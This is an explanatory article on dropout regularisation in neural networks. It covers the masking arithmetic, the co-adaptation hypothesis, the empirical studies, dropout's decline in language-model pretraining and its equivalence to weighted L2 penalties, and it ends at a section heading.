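# Dropout, co-adaptation and how information is spread across a layer's weights

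## What dropout does to a layer and its weight matrix

Dropout is a method for training artificial neural networks that switches off a new random share of the neurons for each training example and scales up the rest to keep the signal's average size the same. After training, all the neurons are active. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues at the University of Toronto introduced the method in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to do well on its training examples and worse on new ones. They proposed that dropout works by stopping neurons from becoming useful only in the presence of particular other neurons. Researchers still disagree about how far that explanation holds and about what dropout does to a network's weights, and both disputes depend on a small amount of matrix arithmetic.

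### Neurons, rows and columns

A neuron, or unit, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common choice of function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A layer is a set of units that all read the same inputs. Write $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the inputs and $w_{ij}$ for the weight that receiving unit $i$ puts on input $j$. Then

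$$y_i=\sum_j w_{ij}x_j,\qquad\text{or in matrix form}\qquad y=Wx,$$

and unit $i$ passes on $f(y_i)$, where $f$ is the nonlinear function. (Most layers also add a constant to each sum, the bias. Dropout leaves it alone, so the formulas omit it.)

The weight $w_{ij}$ connects sending unit $j$ to receiving unit $i$. Row $i$ of $W$ therefore holds the incoming weights of unit $i$, which it uses to form its sum. Column $j$ holds the outgoing weights of unit $j$, which set how strongly it acts on each unit of the next layer. PyTorch stores weights this way, so a layer with 20 inputs and 30 outputs has a matrix of 30 rows and 20 columns.

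### Overfitting

Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so practitioners keep some data aside and measure performance on that, as Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists*. Hinton and colleagues explain that when training data are scarce, many different settings of the weights fit them almost perfectly, and nearly all of those settings do worse on new data.

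Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a language model with 150 million weights on only 75 million tokens (words or pieces of words), going through the same text 100 times. The loss on held-out text reached its minimum, 4.015, on the 16th pass and then rose for the rest of the run.

### The dropout step

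Dropout acts on the outputs of a layer before the next layer reads them. It has one setting, the keep probability $\theta$, which is the chance that a unit stays on; the dropout rate is $1-\theta$. For each training example the computer draws a mask, one independent random number $r_j$ per unit, equal to 1 with probability $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. It multiplies each unit's output by its mask entry and divides by $\theta$:

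$$\tilde x_j=\frac{r_j}{\theta}\,x_j,\qquad y=W\tilde x.$$

The backward pass, which computes how to change each weight, uses the same mask as the forward pass. Each example gets its own mask, even within a batch.

Dividing by $\theta$ keeps the average right. The factor $r_j/\theta$ equals $1/\theta$ with probability $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1. Its mean square is $\theta\cdot 1/\theta^2=1/\theta$, and subtracting the squared mean gives the variance:

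$$\lambda=\frac1\theta-1=\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}.$$

This is the noise strength. It equals 1 when half the units are off and falls to about 0.11 when a tenth are.

Current libraries divide the surviving activations by $\theta$ during training, so at test time every unit stays on with no mask and no rescaling. The Toronto group originally left the surviving units unscaled in training and multiplied the outgoing weights by $\theta$ at test time. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) note in *Dropout*, the fuller journal account of the method, that the two versions are equivalent if the learning rate and starting weights are adjusted to match.

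The meaning of $p$ varies between sources. For Srivastava and colleagues, it is the probability of keeping a unit. In PyTorch's *Dropout* module and the *Dropout* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, it is the probability of removing one. The two conventions agree at 0.5, but someone who copies 0.8 from the 2014 paper into a library such as PyTorch gets a noise strength of 4 instead of 0.25.

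### One forward pass with four units

Suppose four hidden units (units between the network's input and its output) have outputs $x=(2,4,1,3)$ and feed two units in the next layer through

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&-1&1\\0&1&2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without dropout, the first receiving unit's sum is $2+2-1+3=6$ and the second's is $0+4+2-3=3$. If $\theta=0.5$ and the mask is $(1,0,1,0)$, units 2 and 4 go to zero and the other two double, so $\tilde x=(4,0,2,0)$. The sums become $4-2=2$ and $0+4=4$.

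That is one draw. Four units allow $2^4=16$ masks, all equally likely at $\theta=0.5$, and the first receiving unit's sum ranges over them from $-2$ (only unit 3 on) to 14 (only unit 3 off). Added together, the 16 values come to 96, an average of 6, exactly the sum without dropout. For the spread, note that the mask entries are independent, so the variances of the four terms add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_i)=\lambda\sum_j w_{ij}^2x_j^2.$$

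For the first unit this gives a variance of $4+4+1+9=18$, or a standard deviation of about 4.2 around a mean of 6. Half of the variance comes from unit 4, whose contribution of 3 is the largest. Dropout is called multiplicative noise because the noise on each term is proportional to the term's size. A unit whose output is zero adds no noise.

Changing the keep probability leaves the mean at 6 and alters only the spread:

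| Keep probability $\theta$ | Dropout rate | Noise strength $\lambda$ | Variance of the first sum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 18 | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 72 | 8.5 |

The mean is exact only up to this point in the calculation. Suppose the first receiving unit is a ReLU. One of the 16 masks gives a sum of $-2$, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the average output over all masks is 98/16, or 6.125, whereas the full network gives 6. In a deep network such discrepancies pass from layer to layer, so running the full network at test time only approximates averaging over all the masks. However, Hinton and colleagues point out that for a network with a single hidden layer and a softmax output (the usual way of turning sums into class probabilities), the full network with scaled weights gives exactly the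 geometric mean of the predictions from all possible masks.

For deeper networks the evidence is empirical. Srivastava and colleagues classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset by sampling many masks per test image and averaging the predictions. They needed about 50 samples to match a single pass through the full network, and more samples did slightly better, by less than one standard deviation.

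### Zeros or Gaussian noise

Any independent random factors with mean 1 and variance $\lambda$ give the same mean and variance for $y$, so the mask doesn't have to be made of zeros and ones. Srivastava and colleagues also tried multiplying each output by a draw from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 1 and variance $(1-\theta)/\theta$. This noise almost never removes a unit completely, but at $\lambda=1$ it flips the sign of a unit's output about 16% of the time, which ordinary (Bernoulli) dropout cannot do.

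Over ten random seeds, the test error on MNIST was 1.08% with Bernoulli noise and 0.95% with Gaussian noise, both ±0.04. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the errors were 12.6% and 12.5%, a difference well within the error bars. The 2014 paper describes these results as preliminary, and two image datasets are weak evidence for preferring Gaussian noise. The results do suggest that dropout doesn't need to remove units completely, and that much of its effect comes from noise that grows with the signal. This makes dropout easier to analyse, because derivations often need only the mean and variance of the noise.

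### Which weights disappear

The four hidden units sit in a small network with three inputs and two outputs. The weight matrix between the inputs and the hidden units has four rows and three columns. The matrix between the hidden units and the outputs is the $W$ of the worked example, with two rows and four columns. Together they hold 20 weights.

Switching off hidden unit 2 removes row 2 of the matrix below, because those three weights only compute an output that the mask discards. It also removes column 2 of the matrix above, because those two weights now multiply zero. These five weights have no influence on the result for this example. The mask $(1,0,1,0)$ switches off two units and so removes ten weights. The remaining weights form a smaller complete network, a "thinned" one in the terminology of the 2014 paper, with a $2\times3$ matrix below and a $2\times2$ matrix above.

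A dropped unit's weights stay in memory. Their gradient (the signal that tells training how to change them) is zero for this example, and they are used again whenever a later mask keeps the unit. A network with $n$ units that dropout can switch off contains $2^n$ thinned networks, all sharing one set of weights, and training samples most of them rarely or never. If dropout also acts on the inputs, a weight in the lower matrix is used only when both the input and the hidden unit it connects are kept. Srivastava and colleagues often found it best to drop 20% of the inputs and 50% of the hidden units. At those rates, such a weight is used in $0.8\times0.5$, or 40%, of the examples.

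Each mask entry applies to a whole column of the matrix above, so every receiving unit loses input from the same units at the same time. In the example, both sums lost the contributions of units 2 and 4. Noise applied to each weight separately could affect each receiving unit differently.

Sources differ on whether the weights leading into a unit form a row or a column of the matrix. Keras' *Dense layer*, the equivalent component in another popular library, puts the input, as a row of numbers, to the left of a weight matrix with one row per input and one column per receiving unit. That is the transpose of the arrangement above. The 2014 dropout paper uses both conventions. Its section on ordinary networks gives each receiving unit a row, while its section on restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of network with two-way connections, gives each hidden unit a column. So the claim that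 dropout deletes a row of the weight matrix may be correct, or may describe the matrix on the wrong side of the unit, depending on the author's convention. It is safer to check whether the weights in question lead into a unit or out of it.

### From 2012 to present-day language models

Dropout substantially reduced test error in its first experiments. On MNIST, the best published result for a standard network without special tricks was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Hinton and colleagues reduced this to about 130 by dropping half the hidden units and capping the size of each unit's incoming weights, and to about 110 by also dropping a fifth of the input pixels. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, dropout in a single layer reduced the error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%.

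How much dropout helps depends on the amount of training data. When Srivastava and colleagues varied the size of the MNIST training set, dropout gave no improvement at 100 or 500 images, because the network could memorise so few images despite the noise from dropout. The gain grew with more data up to a point, then shrank because there was less overfitting to prevent.

During pretraining, the long first stage in which a large language model learns to predict text, the model usually reads an enormous body of text about once. Dropout has therefore become less common at this stage. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline from a rate of 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and then to models such as LLaMA whose developers report no dropout. In his August 2025 architecture survey, *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, Raschka also finds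 dropout rare in modern language models and attributes this to single-pass training.

Liu and colleagues also made the comparison directly by pretraining BERT and two sizes of Pythia, up to 1.4 billion weights, with dropout rates between 0 and 0.3. The models without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it. These models are small by current standards, but the result agrees with what developers of much larger ones already do.

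Overfitting returns when developers run short of new text and train on the same text many times, as in the 100-pass run described earlier. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which a dropout rate of 0.1 combined with strong weight decay (a steady shrinking of all the weights) lowered the held-out loss of a model with 0.6 billion weights. Because the experiment combined the two, it doesn't show how much dropout contributed. Researchers in this area now often add noise to the input text instead. Xu and colleagues add a second training loss on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, and estimate that this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique data. Chen and colleagues replace 15% of the input tokens with random ones, which lowers their best held-out loss from 4.015 to 3.841.

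Fine-tuning, the later training of a finished model on a narrower task, often goes over a small dataset several times, and dropout is still used there. Liu and colleagues argue against dropout in pretraining, but they used it when fine-tuning all their BERT models, at a rate of 0.15 for a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They did not compare fine-tuning with and without it, so their work does not show whether dropout helped.

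## What co-adaptation is and why dropout should prevent it

A hidden unit is co-adapted when it reduces the network's error only while particular other units are present. Hinton and colleagues, who called hidden units feature detectors, described such a unit as "only helpful in the context of several other specific feature detectors". Co-adaptation is easy to confuse with correlation, redundancy and synergy. Units are redundant when each supplies the same information, and synergistic when together they supply information that none of them supplies alone.

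### Three pairs of units

Suppose a signal $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a unit in the next layer should output $s$. If it always outputs 0, its mean squared error is 1. Each of the following pairs of hidden units, A and B, lets the unit output $s$ exactly.

- **Cancelling errors.** A outputs $s+e$ and B outputs $s-e$, where $e$ is a random error with mean 0 and mean square 4, independent of $s$. The next layer adds half of each, and the errors cancel.
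- **Copies.** A and B both output $s$, and the next layer again adds half of each.
- **XOR.** A and B are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and $s$ is $+1$ when they differ and $-1$ when they agree. This is the logical function XOR, "one or the other but not both". The next layer recovers $s$ by multiplying the two outputs and flipping the sign, which takes a nonlinear step.

The last column of the table averages the error over the four possible masks at $\theta=0.5$, with surviving outputs doubled.

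| Pair | Correlation of A and B | Error, both present | Error, one missing | Average error under dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling errors | −0.6 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Copies | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The cancelling pair and the XOR pair are both co-adapted, because with one unit missing, the other is useless or harmful. Under dropout, both pairs do worse than a constant output of 0, so training will shrink the weights on them or find other features. The copies do well, since a single unit that outputs $s$, read with weight 1, would have an average error of 1 under dropout, and a second copy halves it. Dropout therefore favours duplicated units over units that depend on each other to be useful.

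The correlations don't follow this pattern. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021) point out in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* that two variables can be correlated without interacting in their effect on an outcome, and can interact without being correlated.

Co-adaptation also depends on how the next layer uses the units, as well as on what information they hold. Suppose the next layer gives the two copies of $s$ weights 2 and −1. The sum $2s-s$ is still right, and each copy still holds all the information, but removing the first copy leaves $-s$, which always has the wrong sign.

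### The argument from missing partners

Hinton and colleagues' case for dropout has four steps:

1. In training, any of a unit's partners may be missing.
2. The unit must therefore reduce the error alongside many different sets of partners.
3. It therefore comes to detect a feature that is useful in general.
4. Such features carry over to new data, so overfitting falls.

They compared this with a theory of why sex evolved. A child receives half its genes from each parent, which breaks up sets of genes that work well only together. According to the theory, sex evolved despite this apparent disadvantage because natural selection favours genes that work well with many random partners, a property its proponents call mixability. Srivastava and colleagues added a comparison with conspiracies, arguing that ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause trouble than one plot in which fifty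 people must all play their parts. If each person does their part nine times in ten, a five-person plot succeeds 59% of the time and a fifty-person plot about 0.5%.

A common textbook illustration is a face detector in which one hidden unit responds to noses, and the next layer uses that unit to decide whether an image contains a face. Dropout sometimes removes the nose unit during training. Training can compensate by making the next layer use mouths and eyes as well, or by producing a second nose unit.

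The argument holds only if the network learns the first solution, but the random masks allow either. At $\theta=0.5$ any one nose unit is missing half the time, while at least one of four copies is present 94% of the time. Srivastava and colleagues called copying "a poor solution" for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to protect it from noise, which is that cleverer codes of the same length do better. This shows that copying makes poor use of a limited number of units, but not that gradient descent finds the better code, so only measurements of trained networks can justify the step from "useful in many contexts" to "useful in general".

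The first step is true by construction, but it is stronger than the argument needs. The results with Gaussian noise suggest that it is enough for a partner to be unreliable.

*Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley, 2026) bears on the second step. Pan and colleagues trained small networks on the MNIST digits and removed random hidden units both in training and at test time, varying the two rates separately. At a training dropout rate of 0.1, more training data lowered the test loss when the test removed fewer than about 60% of the hidden units, and raised it when the test removed more. When the test removed 70% of the units, more data lowered the loss only if the training rate was above about 0.25. Networks trained at rates above about 0.7 hardly learned at all.

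So units trained with dropout keep working in contexts where units trained with less of it would fail. The experiment doesn't show whether this is because each unit is useful by itself or because the network has spare units. The rise in loss with more data could mean that co-adaptation builds up as the network fits more examples, or just that a better-trained network is more confident when damage makes it wrong.

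### Evidence from handwritten digits

The first evidence that dropout produces generally useful features came from images of a network's weights. Each unit in the first hidden layer has one incoming weight per pixel, so its weights form an image of the pattern that excites it. Hinton and colleagues compared these images for networks with two layers of 500 hidden units, trained with and without dropout. The images looked like pen strokes with dropout and were hard to interpret without it.

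Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. Each had a single layer of 256 hidden units. Without dropout, no single unit seemed to detect anything meaningful, but with half the units dropped during training, they appeared to detect edges, strokes and spots. The researchers concluded that dropout breaks up co-adaptation and that this is probably the main reason it reduces error on new data.

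The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The two autoencoders had similar reconstruction errors on test images, so any co-adaptation the pictures show did not noticeably hurt reconstruction. The features were also judged only by eye. Dropout also lowered the units' mean activation from about 2.0 to 0.7, with most units near zero on any given image, and this sparsity may partly explain the cleaner features.

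Srivastava's master's thesis, *Improving Neural Networks with Dropout* (2013), reports the opposite contrast in restricted Boltzmann machines. The standard machine's features were sharply defined and stroke-like, and the dropout machine's were coarser, though the dropout machine had fewer units that did nothing.

The drop in test error is much firmer. The headline MNIST figures from 2012 overstate what dropout did by itself, though, because the dropout networks also had a cap on each unit's incoming weights. Srivastava and colleagues later compared regularisers (methods for reducing overfitting) on a single architecture with three hidden layers:

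| Regulariser | Errors per 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 162 |
| Weight decay, then a penalty on absolute weight size late in training | 160 |
| Weight decay and a sparsity penalty | 155 |
| Cap on incoming weights | 135 |
| Dropout and weight decay | 125 |
| Dropout and cap on incoming weights | 105 |

Dropout removed 37 errors when added to weight decay and 30 when added to the cap. Without dropout, replacing weight decay with the cap removed 27 errors, nearly as many. The 2012 experiments on pretrained networks used no cap, and dropout during fine-tuning cut one network's errors from 118 to 92. In five runs of another kind of network, ordinary fine-tuning gave between 88 and 103 errors, and adding dropout gave between 77 and 83.

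Dropout clearly reduced overfitting on these tasks, but an error count can't show whether it did so by preventing co-adaptation. Two later lines of work addressed that question.

### Counting interactions

Lengerich and colleagues measured pure interactions in place of co-adaptation because they are easier to measure. A pure interaction of order $k$ is variation in an outcome that depends on $k$ variables jointly and that no smaller group can account for. XOR is a pure interaction of order 2. They argue that most complex co-adaptations are pure interactions.

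This leaves out interactions through the loss, such as the one between the cancelling pair, A and B. The next layer only adds A and B, so they don't interact there. They interact only in the loss, which squares the sum and so produces a term that multiplies A by B.

A product of $k$ variables survives dropout only if the mask keeps all $k$, which has probability $\theta^k$. Meanwhile the number of possible interactions grows with $k$, since there are $\binom{N}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ variables out of $N$. For 25 variables and $\theta=0.5$:

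| Order $k$ | Possible interactions | Chance of survival | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.25 | 75 |
| 3 | 2,300 | 0.125 | 287.5 |
| 4 | 12,650 | 0.0625 | 790.6 |

With these numbers, the product keeps rising until $k=8$, although Lengerich and colleagues describe the two trends as effectively cancelling. Dropout still shifts the balance a long way towards simple effects. Without it, the number of possible interactions peaks at orders 12 and 13 and totals about 34 million. Weighting each interaction by its probability of surviving dropout reduces the total to about 25,000.

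They prove that masking the inputs shrinks the average of a $k$-way product to $\theta^k$ times its original size, and that the corresponding gradients shrink by the same factor, so the network learns high-order interactions more slowly. Their masks leave the surviving inputs unscaled. The usual rescaling restores the average of the product exactly, and the penalty then comes from noise. If training fits a coefficient $c$ to a $k$-way product whose true coefficient is 1, the expected squared error is proportional to

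$$1-2c+\frac{c^2}{\theta^k},$$

which is smallest at $c=\theta^k$. So the learned coefficients are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for orders 1, 2 and 3, the same as the shrinkage without rescaling.

To see whether real networks behave this way, the group fitted decision trees to a trained network's outputs. Trees of depth 1 captured the effects of single variables, trees of depth 2 captured the pairwise interactions that remained, and so on. In their first experiment, they trained networks on 1,500 examples with 25 random inputs and a random target, so any pattern the networks found was spurious. In networks with 32 units per layer, dropout on either the inputs or the hidden units shrank the spurious effects, the high-order ones most.

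With 128 units per layer, dropping inputs worked as well as before, but dropping hidden units made little difference. This matters because the 2012 argument is about hidden units. Dropout on a hidden layer penalises combinations of hidden units, but a single hidden unit can combine many inputs. A wide layer can contain many such units, so the network can still learn spurious combinations of inputs without its hidden units depending on each other.

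If dropout suppresses interactions, it should hurt performance when the interactions are real. Lengerich and colleagues added $k$ random features to a document-classification dataset, along with a new class that was correct whenever all $k$ features exceeded 0.5. They report that the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 to 0.25 to 0.125 as $k$ went from 1 to 3. This is weak evidence, because for $k=2$ and $k=3$ neighbouring rates gave the same accuracy to two decimal places. In a second test, they predicted demand for New York's hire bikes, which depends jointly on the hour, the day and the week. The best dropout rate was zero, and high rates did worse on test data.

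Weight decay had only a modest effect on interactions, and when the researchers made it strong enough to match dropout's effect, the networks learned to output a constant.

These results limit the last step of the 2012 argument to joint effects that are accidents of the training set. Suppressing those effects reduces overfitting, but dropout also suppresses real joint effects, which are part of what the network should learn.

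### Averaging many networks

Hinton and colleagues gave a second explanation that doesn't depend on what individual units learn. Averaging the predictions of many different models usually reduces error, because their mistakes partly cancel. Bagging, an older method, trains each model on its own random sample of the data and averages their predictions. Dropout could be an extreme form of bagging in which the models are thinned networks that share weights.

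Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, first tested whether the full network approximates the average over dropout masks. In networks with 20 hidden units, they computed the average over all $2^{20}$ masks, about a million. On seven tasks, its test error did not differ significantly from that of a single pass with scaled weights.

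To remove the weight sharing, they then trained 360 separate networks on MNIST, each with one fixed mask and its own random sample of the training images, and averaged the predictions. The average had a test error of 1.66%, against 1.06% for a single network trained with dropout. Averaging a few hundred thinned networks doesn't reproduce the benefit, so sharing weights seems to matter. Sharing also places each unit in many different contexts, as the co-adaptation account requires. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 360 networks used settings chosen for dropout and dropout's implicit ensemble is vastly larger.

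Their third experiment tested whether dropout works simply by making the network robust to noise. They invented a training rule, dropout boosting, that uses the same random masks as ordinary dropout but a different error signal. Ordinary dropout updates the current thinned network's weights according to that network's own error. Dropout boosting updates the same weights according to the error of the whole ensemble's averaged prediction. If the ensemble classifies an image correctly and with confidence but the thinned network gets it wrong, ordinary dropout corrects the thinned network, while boosting leaves it almost unchanged.

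They trained 50 networks with dropout boosting and 50 without noise, using the same settings as for 50 dropout networks. Dropout was consistently better than training without noise, but boosting was not (p > 0.7). Noise alone is therefore not enough, and the gain depends on training each thinned network to predict correctly without the missing units.

The failure of dropout boosting to match dropout is evidence against the idea that dropout only teaches tolerance of noise, but it doesn't show whether dropout helps by averaging or by preventing co-adaptation, because boosting should fail under either explanation. Boosting trains the ensemble as a single model, so its members are no longer the separate predictors that bagging needs. It also lets units keep correcting the errors of units that are currently missing. Warde-Farley and colleagues left open how much of the benefit comes from the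 huge ensemble and how much from the mixability of the units.

### Useful co-adaptation and data seen once

Some cooperation between units may be worth keeping. In *Curriculum Dropout*, Morerio, Cavazza and colleagues (2017) distinguish positive co-adaptations from negative ones. In networks trained on images, the positive kind includes clusters of units that respond together to faces, dogs or wheels. Similar responses appear in networks trained on different images, so the clusters are not specific to one training set. A network with random weights has no co-adaptation to prevent, and Morerio and colleagues argue that the harmful kind appears later, once the network begins to fit the particular images it has seen.

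They therefore start with no dropout and phase it in. After $t$ of $T$ training steps, the keep probability is

$$\theta(t)=\bar\theta+(1-\bar\theta)\,e^{-10t/T},$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the final value. If $\bar\theta=0.5$, the keep probability falls to 0.68 after a tenth of training and to 0.52 after three tenths. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a network without dropout reached 39.70% accuracy. Constant dropout added 1.01 points and the schedule added 1.66. On Caltech-256, with larger photographs in 256 classes, the gains were 2.36 and 3.23 points. On MNIST, a fully connected network did no better with the schedule than with constant dropout. The reverse schedule, which begins with heavy dropout and phases it out, did worse than constant dropout throughout.

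The results show that dropout is less useful early in training. Morerio and colleagues did not measure co-adaptation, so we can't conclude from them that early co-adaptations are valuable. Training with little noise at first may simply find a good starting point faster.

Hinton and colleagues compared dropout to naive Bayes, a familiar and more extreme method that trains each input feature separately to predict the class and then multiplies the predictions. With very little data, naive Bayes often does much better than logistic regression, which trains each feature to work in the context of all the others.

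Large language models pretrained in a single pass over the data are at the opposite extreme. Each example is new to the model, so a combination of units that worked only on earlier examples raises the loss on later ones, and training corrects it. Dropout masks still make every partner unreliable, but they have little overfitting left to prevent, and they remove part of the model's capacity at each step. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) therefore suggested setting the dropout rate to zero in the first pass and raising it as the data repeat.

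In pretraining experiments by Liu and colleagues, dropout made single-pass models worse, which agrees with this reasoning. In their largest model, a dropout rate of 0.3 did more harm than a rate of 0.15.

They also tested whether dropout affects how the models store facts. They took statements that link a subject to an object, swapped the objects at random, and edited their BERT models to give the new answers, then tested the edits on rephrasings left out of the editing. One editing method, MEND, which turns a fine-tuning gradient into a targeted change of weights, succeeded more often on models pretrained without dropout. Another, ReFT, which changes activations instead of weights, worked equally well on models pretrained with and without dropout.

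Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of each fact, so that changing weights in one place is less likely to affect them all. If so, dropout discouraged cooperation in these models and encouraged duplication, like the copied pair in the table of three pairs. But they did not look for the copies directly, and they attribute the lack of a difference with ReFT to how that method works.

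## How multiplicative noise spreads a signal over coefficients

In the earlier table of three pairs, two copied units had a fifth of the error of two cancelling units under dropout. Both errors follow from a formula that is exact for linear regression, a network with inputs, one output and no hidden layer. The formula replaces the noise with a penalty, an extra loss term that depends on the weights.

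### The penalty in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a target $t$ as the weighted sum $\sum_j w_jx_j$, and training minimises the average squared error. Suppose dropout multiplies each input by its own random factor $m_j=r_j/\theta$, which has mean 1 and variance $\lambda$. For one example, the error splits into two parts:

$$t-\sum_j w_jx_jm_j=\Big(t-\sum_j w_jx_j\Big)-\sum_j w_jx_j(m_j-1).$$

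The bracket is the error without dropout, and it is the same for every mask. The sum after it is noise with mean 0. Squaring the whole expression gives the square of the bracket, the square of the noise, and a cross term that multiplies the two. Averaged over masks, the cross term vanishes because the noise has mean 0. The mean square of the noise is the variance derived earlier for a weighted sum, $\lambda\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2$. Averaging over the examples as well gives

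$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(t-\sum_j w_j\tilde x_j\Big)^2\Big]=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(t-\sum_j w_jx_j\Big)^2\Big]+\lambda\sum_j w_j^2\,\mathbb E[x_j^2].$$

*Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model* (Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2024) traces this result to the 2014 dropout paper. Gaussian factors with the same mean and variance give exactly the same penalty.

Positive and negative contributions $w_jx_j$ can offset each other in the ordinary loss, which depends on their sum, but not in the penalty, which depends on the sum of their squares.

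### Copies and cancellation

Take two identical inputs with mean square 1, and a target equal to either of them. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, so the ordinary loss can't distinguish between them. At $\lambda=1$ the penalty can:

- weights 10 and −9 cost $100+81=181$;
- a single weight of 1 costs 1;
- two weights of 0.5 cost $0.25+0.25=0.5$.

For $k$ identical inputs whose weights add up to $S$, the sum of squares splits exactly:

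$$\sum_j w_j^2=\frac{S^2}{k}+\sum_j\Big(w_j-\frac Sk\Big)^2.$$

The first term penalises the total and shrinks as the number of copies grows. The second penalises dividing the total unevenly. For the weights 10 and −9, the terms are 0.5 and 180.5, so nearly all of the penalty comes from the cancellation. The second term is zero when the weights are equal, so dropout penalises cancellation and rewards sharing the total equally.

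The same formula gives the errors in the earlier table, where every weight is 0.5. The cancelling units each have a mean square of 5, so their penalty is $2\times0.25\times5=2.5$. For the copies, which have a mean square of 1, the penalty is 0.5.

### Letting the total shrink

Training doesn't have to keep the total at 1. A smaller total fits the target less well but brings in less noise. With $k$ copies sharing equally, the expected loss is

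$$(1-S)^2+\frac{\lambda}{k}S^2,\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad S=\frac{1}{1+\lambda/k}.$$

At $\lambda=1$:

| Copies $k$ | Best total weight | Weight on each copy | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With $k$ copies, the effective noise strength falls from $\lambda$ to $\lambda/k$. For a single input, the best weight is $1/(1+\lambda)$, which equals the keep probability $\theta$.

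Noise spreads weight only over inputs that carry the same information. If an input has no substitute, dropout just shrinks its weight. Clara and colleagues show that when the inputs are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero over the data, the standard rescaled form of dropout multiplies every ordinary least-squares weight by $\theta$ and moves no weight between inputs. This shrinkage doesn't fade as examples accumulate, because the penalty is part of the average loss.

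Dropout gives some weight to an input that is only correlated with a useful one. Suppose the target equals input 1, and input 2 has the same mean square and a correlation of $\rho$ with input 1. Without dropout, the best weights are 1 and 0 for any $\rho$ below 1. With dropout at $\lambda=1$, the best weights are 0.47 and 0.13 for $\rho=0.5$, 0.37 and 0.28 for $\rho=0.9$, and 0.33 each for exact copies. Input 2 doesn't improve a noise-free prediction, so it gets weight only because it can stand in for input 1.

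Linear regression can spread a signal only over the copies of it that the inputs already contain. A network with hidden layers can also create copies, and whether it does depends partly on each learned feature's signal-to-noise ratio.

### L2, L1 and additive noise

Two common penalties depend only on the weights. The L2 penalty, used in weight decay, is proportional to $\sum_j w_j^2$, and linear regression with this penalty is called ridge regression. The L1 penalty is proportional to $\sum_j|w_j|$.

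Additive noise leads back to L2. If the noise adds to each input an independent random number of variance $\sigma^2$, in place of multiplying it, the same derivation gives the penalty $\sigma^2\sum_j w_j^2$. As van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, point out, ridge regression results from any noise that preserves the mean and has a variance independent of the data. Dropout's variance does depend on the data, so its penalty weights each $w_j^2$ by the input's mean square. (Their closed-form solution for dropout prints the noise strength as $\theta(1-\theta)$, but their own list of variances gives $(1-\theta)/\theta$, which is correct.)

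For two identical inputs with mean square 1, the dropout and L2 penalties are both 181 for weights of 10 and −9, 1 for weights of 1 and 0, and 0.5 for two weights of 0.5. The L1 penalties are 19, 1 and 1, so L1 penalises cancellation but gives the same penalty to one weight of 1 as to two of 0.5.

Dropout and L2 lead to different weights when the copies differ in scale. In this example, input 1 equals the target and input 2 equals twice the target. All four settings below fit the target perfectly, and every penalty has strength 1.

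| Weights | Contributions to the output | Dropout | L2 or additive noise | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.25 | **0.5** |
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.68 | **0.2** | 0.6 |

The lowest value in each penalty column is in bold. Dropout equalises the inputs' contributions, L2 gives the larger input a larger share, and L1 uses only the larger input. Changing an input's units, say from seconds to minutes, changes the L1 and L2 solutions but not the dropout solution.

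The same difference affects rare inputs. Suppose an input is 1 in 2% of examples and 0 in the rest, and the target equals the input. An L2 penalty of strength 0.1 shrinks its weight from 1 to 0.17, whereas an input that is always 1 would keep a weight of 0.91. Dropout with $\lambda=0.1$ gives a weight of 0.91 for both inputs.

### Reaching the penalty in training

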